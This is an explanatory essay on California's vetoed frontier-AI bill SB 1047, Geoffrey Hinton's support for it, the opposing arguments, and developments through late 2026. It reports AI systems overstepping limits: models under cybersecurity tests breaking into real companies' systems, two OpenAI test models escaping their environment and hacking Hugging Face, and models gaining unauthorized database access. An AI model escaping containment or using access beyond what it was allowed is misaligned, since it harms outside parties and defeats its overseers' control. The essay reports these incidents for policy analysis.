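# Geoffrey Hinton's support for California's SB 1047 and for AI regulation

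## What SB 1047 would have required

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks underlies most of today's AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much to change each connection to reduce the network's errors. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success turned the field towards neural networks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In May 2023 he left Google, where he had worked for a decade, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The next year he publicly supported SB 1047, a California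 bill on the most powerful AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics that October.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The bill addressed catastrophes, not bias, privacy or deepfakes. Its main duties would have fallen on the few developers able to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and not on nearly all the companies that use AI. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), depends heavily on its definitions of "covered model" and "critical harm".

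### Which models it covered

Under SB 1047, a "covered model" would have been one whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. These operations are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their total is the model's training compute. The developer would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with cheap chips of its own could not have avoided coverage by citing its lower actual costs.

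The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing gets cheaper than that, a training run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, so the law would not cover it and the dollar threshold would determine which models are covered. That threshold would also have risen with California's consumer price index from 2026.

A separate threshold applies to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, becomes the developer of a new covered model and takes on the duties for it. The original developer's duties extend to "covered model derivatives", which include plain copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the compute threshold. Read literally, though, the definition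 oddly covers a smaller fine-tuning job only if it cost more than $10 million, which seems to make the cheaper ones neither derivatives nor new covered models.

Legislators expected the compute thresholds to become outdated. From 1 January 2027, the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, would have set both thresholds by regulation and updated them every year. It would have had to consider how much computing went into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and comments from academics, industry and open-source developers. The dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute, so however far the agency lowered the main compute threshold, the bill would not have covered a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million. If the agency had missed the deadline, the original compute thresholds would have stayed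 in force until it acted.

### What counted as critical harm

The bill lists four kinds of critical harm, each of which a model must cause or "materially enable":

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that produces mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that produce mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model either carries out the attack or supplies precise instructions for it;
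- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties". One of its exclusions greatly narrowed the range of harms that counted by leaving out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Harm from a model repeating a textbook passage on nerve agents would not have counted, but harm from a model talking a novice through the steps the textbook leaves out might have. Developers would have had to assess what their models added to the means people already had, which is harder to measure than whether a model will discuss a dangerous subject.

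### The developer's duties

Before training begins, the developer must protect the model against theft and misuse, including by attackers with the skill and resources of a state hacking group. It must also write a safety and security protocol, which most of the other duties depend on. The protocol sets out the developer's protections against critical harm, its testing procedure and the conditions in which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff complied. Senior employees are responsible for carrying it out. The developer must publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The developer does not need official approval for the protocol or a licence to train the model.

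SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests would have had to account for later changes by others, such as removing the model's safeguards or connecting it to new tools, and for the chance that someone could use it to build another dangerous model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable to it. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

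The bill would also have barred the developer from using such a model itself, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. The pre-release duties would have applied once a company put a new model to work on its own software, even months before public release.

The developer must be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which means halting training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty does not cover copies on other people's machines, an important limit for developers who let anyone download their model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Before a shutdown, the developer must consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

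Starting on 1 January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have examined each year whether the developer had complied, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, with the first due within 30 days of the model's release or first internal use.

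The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Four kinds of event count as safety incidents if they demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of the model to cause such harm.

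The bill would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care, which comes from negligence law. Under that standard, a developer must take the precautions a sensible developer would take, but need not guarantee safety. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of firms making similarly powerful models. No single factor would have been decisive. The comparison with other firms would probably have put pressure on laggards, but it would have offered less protection if the whole industry was lax.

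Steve Bennett, who presented the bill on the Assembly floor, called it "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with" and said that it only made companies do their own due diligence (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor*, 2024). His description is fair to the protocol, which the developer writes for itself, but it understates the yearly audits and the ban on releasing a model that remains too dangerous.

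### Enforcement, whistleblowers and new public bodies

The attorney general would have enforced the duties by suing. The largest penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. It would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that filed a poor protocol but caused no such harm or threat would not have faced that fine, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. A developer could not have used its contracts to pass the liability to customers.

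Under SB 1047, developers could not have stopped employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliated against them for doing so. "Employees" would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risks. An employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the model was not a covered one and the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

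The bill would also have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was and whether they intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

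SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The board would have had to approve the agency's regulations on thresholds and audits, and its guidance on preventing critical harm, before they took effect.

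The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, to be housed within the University of California if possible. A 14-member consortium was to deliver a plan by 1 January 2026, but only if the legislature first funded the work.

### Two models at the same price

Suppose two models each cost $150 million to train. Model A took 1.2 x 10^26 operations and Model B took 6 x 10^25, perhaps because B was trained earlier, when computing was more expensive. Both models meet the bill's $100 million test, but only A also meets the compute test, so the bill would have covered only A.

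A's developer has to secure its systems, build the shutdown capability and publish its protocol before training starts. Suppose training ends in the summer of 2026 and engineers begin using the model for their own programming on 1 September. The developer must finish its assessment and put its safeguards in place by then, and must submit its first compliance statement by 1 October, even if the public release is not until November. If tests show that A could help a novice make a pathogen capable of mass casualties, the developer has to reduce that risk to a reasonable level before the engineers start. If the developer discovers at noon on 10 December that someone has stolen the weights, it has until noon on 13 December to tell the attorney general. An auditor reviews its compliance every year. If a violation leads to injury or damage, the fine can reach $15 million for the first violation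 and $45 million for any later one, in addition to any damages.

B's developer has none of these duties, however capable B turns out to be, though ordinary law still applies. If the same company made both models, the bill would also protect an employee who reported a danger in B, because its whistleblower rules bind any company that has developed a covered model. Whether training compute is a good enough stand-in for danger became a central issue in Newsom's veto.

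### The August amendments and the votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024. The vote was 32–1, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing. Wiener announced the most important changes on 15 August, in response to advice from industry. LegiScan's log of the bill's versions, *Bill Texts* (2024), dates the amended texts to 19 and 22 August.

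An earlier version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division with the power to charge fees. Amendments dropped the division and left the Government Operations Agency to write the rules and the Board of Frontier Models to approve them. Wiener also removed the bill's penalty of perjury for false filings. Developers had originally owed "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm, but the amended bill required reasonable care instead. The new standard depended on how carefully a developer had behaved rather than how confident it could be about the outcome.

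The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. Published accounts give the tally as 49–15, 48–16 or 41–9. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Of the 77 members who answered the roll that morning, 13 have no recorded vote on the bill.

The 41–9 count was probably announced on the floor. Tallies announced during that session were often well below the final ones. For example, the presiding officer announced 42–0 on AB 310, a bill about state hospitals, but the Journal records 74–2. The 41–9 count fits that pattern, and 41 is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber. The 49–15 figure is harder to explain. It has the same total as the official count, so one member switching sides would account for the difference, but the Journal notes no vote change for SB 1047.

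The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again. It approved the changes 30–9 on 29 August, with eight more votes against than in May, and the bill went to Newsom on 9 September.

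## The case Hinton and his co-signers made for the bill

### Hinton's endorsements, February to September 2024

Hinton supported SB 1047 from the beginning. Senator Wiener's office included a statement from him in the press release announcing the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*. Gillmore (2024), in *Legislation Introduced in California to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, dates the release to 8 February, one day after the bill was introduced. Hinton recalled that when he was training the first version of the algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT forty years earlier, nobody, including him, had foreseen how far AI would progress. He remained passionate about what AI could do for science and medicine, but thought it critical to have "legislation with real teeth to address the risks". He said California was a natural place to start because the technology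 had taken off there.

On 28 August, Senator Wiener's office repeated the statement in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Wiener had by then softened the bill with amendments that month, so Hinton's words from February cannot show whether he thought the amended bill would still be effective. His signature on another statement of support in September is better evidence that he did.

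Hinton made his fullest case for the bill on 7 August, shortly before those amendments. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers to support the bill. The other signers were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded the free-licensing organisation Creative Commons, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

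On 9 September, the day the bill went to Newsom, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement backing it. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, the signers included Hinton, as a former Google researcher, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems. They warned that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons, and wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. People who build these models are well placed to judge whether the tests are practical. But the signers spoke only for themselves. They were a small share of the companies' staff, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

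### The letter's argument

The four professors began by arguing that the bill required little of companies, calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They said companies would not need a licence or permission before training or releasing a model. Companies would assess their own risks and would not face strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. These points are accurate, though the bill as passed also included the audits and the release ban.

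The professors worried that people could use AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that companies were building agents, which take significant actions without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but argued that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and that some could emerge within years rather than decades. They gave no probabilities, so readers had to rely heavily on their expertise, but other experts, including LeCun, opposed the bill.

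Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors answered that if the dangers were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them, and if they were real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. That answer works well for liability, which costs a company little unless something goes wrong, but less well for protocols, tests and audits, which cost money either way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar argument in the comments under his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, and a reader objected that companies would have to file their plans in advance. The professors' case therefore also depends on these duties costing little compared with a $100 million model.

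Hinton and his co-signers did not expect companies to keep voluntary commitments when they had "massive incentives" to cut corners. They wrote that aviation and medicines became safe through deliberate effort by industry and governments, and they blamed self-regulation for what had happened at Boeing. American regulators had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing itself, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The comparison with aviation supports a stronger law than SB 1047, because regulators must approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers and the bill required no such approval for a model.

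Leaving risk assessment to the developer also makes employees important, since they may be the only people who know that a safety record is false. The professors strongly endorsed the bill's whistleblower protections and cited employees' accounts of "reckless" development. The California Legislature's June analysis of the bill had already opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier companies about risks as severe as human extinction. Later in August, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned after losing trust in the company, sent state leaders the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

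The professors would have preferred federal rules, but Congress was gridlocked. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had also ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so agencies could no longer count on being able to apply old statutes to AI. California had led on green energy and consumer privacy, and its law would cover any developer doing business there, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. The professors thought it absurd to expect large companies to leave the world's fifth-largest economy over safety testing.

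### What Bengio added

On 15 August, Bengio (2024) published a commentary in Fortune replying to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in the same magazine. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article, which makes it part of the campaign for the bill.

Bengio's main addition was an argument about competition. If one company spends three months testing a model while its rival releases a similar one immediately, the careful company loses customers, even if both would have liked to be careful. Legally requiring both to test removes that disadvantage. This is a better argument for regulation than distrust alone, because it also applies to well-meaning companies.

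Bengio also addressed open models, whose weights anyone can download. People were using one such model to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale, against its developer's terms of use, and nobody could withdraw it. He concluded that developers must address the dangers of far more capable models before releasing them. He welcomed the limit on the bill's shutdown duty but acknowledged that compliance would not be trivial for advanced open models. Aaronson wrote more bluntly that if the law stopped a company from publishing weights that anyone could easily use to start a pandemic, it would be serving its purpose.

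In the article, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' own risk assessments, then wrote that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework". This is awkward because developers would have assessed much of their own risk under SB 1047, subject to the yearly audit.

### Were the letter's factual claims right?

The professors wrote that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify. The professors' description was broadly right, although the bill as passed also covered the largest fine-tuning jobs and computing clusters, which few startups ran.

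Their claim that Europe and China had stricter rules holds overall but not on every point. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. It has no cost threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for a large company far exceeds 10 percent of one model's computing cost. The Act also regulates uses of AI that SB 1047 did not cover, such as hiring. China's 2023 rules require security assessments and algorithm filings for public AI services that could influence public opinion, and they restrict what those services may generate. SB 1047 was stricter in requiring that developers be able to shut a model down fully and have a yearly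 outside audit.

The bill overlapped with voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test products internally and externally before release, protect their models' weights, and report publicly on capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy models if they could not keep severe risks within limits they had set. The professors wrote that companies had already committed to "many" of the bill's measures, which is fair. Wiener overstated the overlap when he said the bill "codifies" existing commitments, because companies had not promised yearly compliance audits for the attorney general or agreed to fines.

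The letter's best-known line was that AI systems with catastrophic potential faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. In California, a hairdresser needs a state licence, and a sandwich shop needs a health permit and receives inspections. No American law required AI developers to get a comparable licence or permit. Ordinary negligence and consumer law did apply to them, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. The line is reasonable as a comparison of rules written for particular trades. SB 1047 would not have changed that comparison much, since AI developers still would not have needed a permit.

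### Have events supported the warning?

The professors predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would look more clearly mistaken "within a year" (by 7 August 2025), once companies released more capable models.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 and gave the reasoning version the same classification. A year earlier, neither company had put a model in its equivalent category.

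The professors were right that the next generation would bring more serious risks, but this does not settle whether California needed the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI had run the tests and added safeguards without it, which an opponent could cite as proof that voluntary measures work. But Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it, despite having promised public reporting. SB 1047 would have required testing before release, though not the publication of every result.

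In 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into real companies' systems, which bears more directly on the professors' worry about agents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called the reported behaviour a "warning shot". Wiener was one of the five signers.

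It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have required reports of these break-ins. The bill's reporting requirement covered models acting without a user's request, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The testers had asked for hacking, but not of those targets.

The harms the professors feared most have not occurred, as far as the public record shows. No one has publicly linked a mass-casualty weapon to help from an AI model, or mass deaths to an AI-driven attack on infrastructure. Even politicians pressing for urgent action describe catastrophe as a future risk. In a letter of 19 November 2026, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper wrote of a growing short-term risk of a catastrophic incident (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), and he would surely have mentioned one that had already happened. Two years without a disaster count against the most urgent readings of the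 warning about "years, rather than decades", though they do not refute it.

Aaronson argued in 2024 that a law like SB 1047 would matter most if the dangers arrived gradually, leaving governments time to respond. Against a sudden loss of control, he thought it would be like tissue paper in front of a tank. So far the record looks more like the gradual case, with worrying test results followed by contained incidents. That favours the bill, since its testing and reporting duties could have given officials earlier and more reliable information. Bores and colleagues, however, wrote that progress would probably outpace government action, and that coordinated efforts by the companies to slow down were likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Even the bill's author had come to think that state laws were not enough.

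### Did California need to act before Congress?

The professors' pessimism about Congress has proved correct for more than two years. Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes in 2025, but as of early December 2026 it had passed no general statute on the safety of frontier models. In January 2025, President Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which the professors had called a good start.

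Washington put more effort into restraining the states. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order against state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its force depended on the lawsuits and grants. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found no sign six months later that the White House had sued a state or withheld grants from one.

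The pressure still had some effect in Utah, where a frontier safety bill stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo opposing it. Other states went ahead, and by September 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had frontier safety laws. Illinois added independent audits of whether developers follow their own policies, which SB 1047 would have required in California.

The federal alternative, set up by an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary. Developers may submit a new model to the government for up to thirty days before wider release, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". By having the government test models, the order goes further than SB 1047, which left testing to the developer. But a company can decline to take part, which is the weakness the professors saw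 in voluntary commitments.

Congress also considered overriding state laws before agreeing on much to replace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Levy reported that leading members of both parties fiercely criticized it. In late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

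The elections improved the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Hickenlooper asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI systems, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Mandatory independent evaluation would be stricter than the self-assessment in SB 1047. These remain proposals for the Congress that convenes in January 2027, and any bill it passes will need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

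## The case against the bill, and Newsom's veto

### Whether the danger was real

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered the employees' September statement within days. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". If he was right, California would impose immediate costs to guard against systems that nobody was close to building.

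People who work at an AI company may well overrate the technology, but that does not explain Hinton's position. He had left Google and had worked on neural networks for longer than LeCun. Recent progress has also counted against LeCun's forecast. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes striking advances over the previous year in fields from mathematics to coding. It also reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that had been hypothetical.

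In August 2024, the technology trade association NetChoice and seven other organisations urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical" (NetChoice, 2024). They wrote that nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties, and that still appears to be true. But the lack of a precedent is a weak argument against a law meant to prevent the first case. The groups also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is correct, a model does not need to learn independently to help someone make a weapon.

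### Open models and universities

Fei-Fei Li, to whom Bengio was replying, made the best-known case for open models in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (2024). She argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model, so liability for other people's misuse would make them defensive. Programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if someone could switch it off. Students and academics, who already have far less computing power than large companies, would lose models they need to study. She called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and said universities would cross it if public investment in AI grew as it should. She also said the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

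Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown duty did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Wiener made a similar defence, pointing to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and to amendments limiting key duties to models "controlled by the developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

These replies address what Li wrote about the shutdown duty, but the bill could still have hurt universities in another way. Academics rarely train models costing $100 million, and instead download the ones that companies such as Meta publish. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to consider what people might do after removing a model's safeguards, which is much easier when they have the weights. A cautious company might have kept a borderline model private, and researchers would have lost access to it without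 being regulated themselves. Bengio accepted that loss for sufficiently dangerous models. The remaining dispute is over how many harmless models companies would also have withheld, which nobody knows because the bill never took effect.

Fortune (2024) reported that opponents also feared the bill would concentrate AI in a few rich companies and let China take the lead. The bill's cost threshold meant that it didn't directly regulate most small companies, so the fear of concentration also depends mainly on whether large companies would have stopped publishing their models.

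### Regulating development or misuse

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in TIME that the bill made the "fundamental mistake" of regulating a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. His newsletter essay *Blenders Versus Bombs* compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. A motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will build a bomb, and Ng thought it unreasonable to hold either the manufacturer or an AI developer liable for what others do with its product. He was criticising an earlier draft of the bill, which used the term "hazardous capability" where the final text has "critical harm".

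NetChoice and its co-signers agreed that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", and said no amendment had fixed this. They quoted eight members of Congress from California, who thought it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". The groups wanted laws that punish people who misuse AI.

The amended bill required reasonable care, not complete control, and an AI developer can do more to prevent misuse than a motor manufacturer can. It can test what a model will help with, train it to refuse harmful requests, and watch for abuse when customers use the model on the company's own servers. Punishing misuse afterwards works fairly well for fraud or deepfakes but poorly for mass killing, since the attacker may expect to die and could never pay for the damage.

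Sometimes there is also no malicious user to punish. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only rules for developers would have addressed this incident.

The groups' criticism of the bill's drafting was stronger. Large customers negotiate private discounts on cloud computing, so the "average market price" in the bill would have been hard to establish. That would have left companies close to the $100 million threshold unsure whether the law applied to them.

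### Immature tests and federal rules

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks was too immature to write into law. She then made the same argument to Newsom in a letter with seven colleagues. Federal standards-setters had not finished the guidance that companies would need.

The employees who signed the September statement thought testing was already feasible, and the bill's standard of reasonable care would have become more demanding as methods improved. Anthropic and OpenAI did test in 2025 whether their models could help with weapons, but the results were inconclusive. A regulator deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable" would have faced the same uncertainty. Still, waiting for better tests means relying on companies to develop them voluntarily.

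OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that national rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress ought to legislate but doubted that it would. Like the four professors, he argued that companies could not escape the law by moving. Kwon's argument for uniform rules is sound if Congress is about to write them, but more than two years later it has not done so.

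Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, had withheld its support from the earlier version and proposed changes, several of which Wiener adopted. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this and did not formally endorse the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, still opposed the amended bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

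### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected first to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. "Smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be equally or more dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security".

He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Regulating AI by how it is used is reasonable in hiring or medicine. It suits SB 1047's subject less well, because the danger would come from what a model could do wherever it was installed, and someone could get instructions for making a pathogen through an ordinary chat window.

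Newsom's last main objection was that rules should rest on evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work and state agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Newsom conceded much to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He therefore did not support OpenAI's main argument against the bill.

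In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend the bill. He said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote that its safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

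Wiener was right that Newsom's objections were in tension. A law could satisfy them by covering small dangerous models and exempting large harmless ones, but it would need a way to tell them apart, and Newsom did not propose one.

### Do size thresholds work?

The best evidence for Newsom's first objection came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan was responding to an OpenAI proposal that companies pace AI development using pretraining loss, a measure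 of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He also published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore have fallen outside SB 1047, whatever they cost, though they were far more capable than any model that existed when the legislature voted. The main reason is that better algorithms produce more capability per operation. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a developer can match a model that took 3 x 10^26 operations using only 10^26, which was the bill's threshold, and any further improvement puts an equally capable model below it.

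Kaplan's comparisons also suggest how much a model can change after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The testing conditions differed, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

None of this proves that the bill would have missed the most dangerous models. Kaplan's statement was about most Claude models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thought the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. But the models below that threshold were general-purpose models from a leading company, not the small, specialised ones that Newsom had in mind, so the gap in coverage is a bigger problem for the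 bill.

The bill let the state revise the compute threshold, but this only partly answers the objection. The revised figure would have applied from January 2027, too late for the models Kaplan described, and the $100 million requirement would have stayed. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a model trained with 8 x 10^25 operations costs $80 million, so the bill would not have covered it even if the agency had halved the compute threshold. NetChoice and its allies had objected to letting the agency revise the definition at all, because companies could not predict what it would do.

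A lower threshold also has problems. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Compute is hard to replace as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, and several of SB 1047's duties began at that point. The threshold only decided who had to run tests, and the tests were supposed to find the danger. Kaplan's alternative combines evaluations of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measure the danger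 more directly, but most come later and need trustworthy evaluators. Newsom was right that the threshold was weak, but a law could have kept the threshold as a first filter and added other ways for a model to be covered.

### From the veto to SB 53

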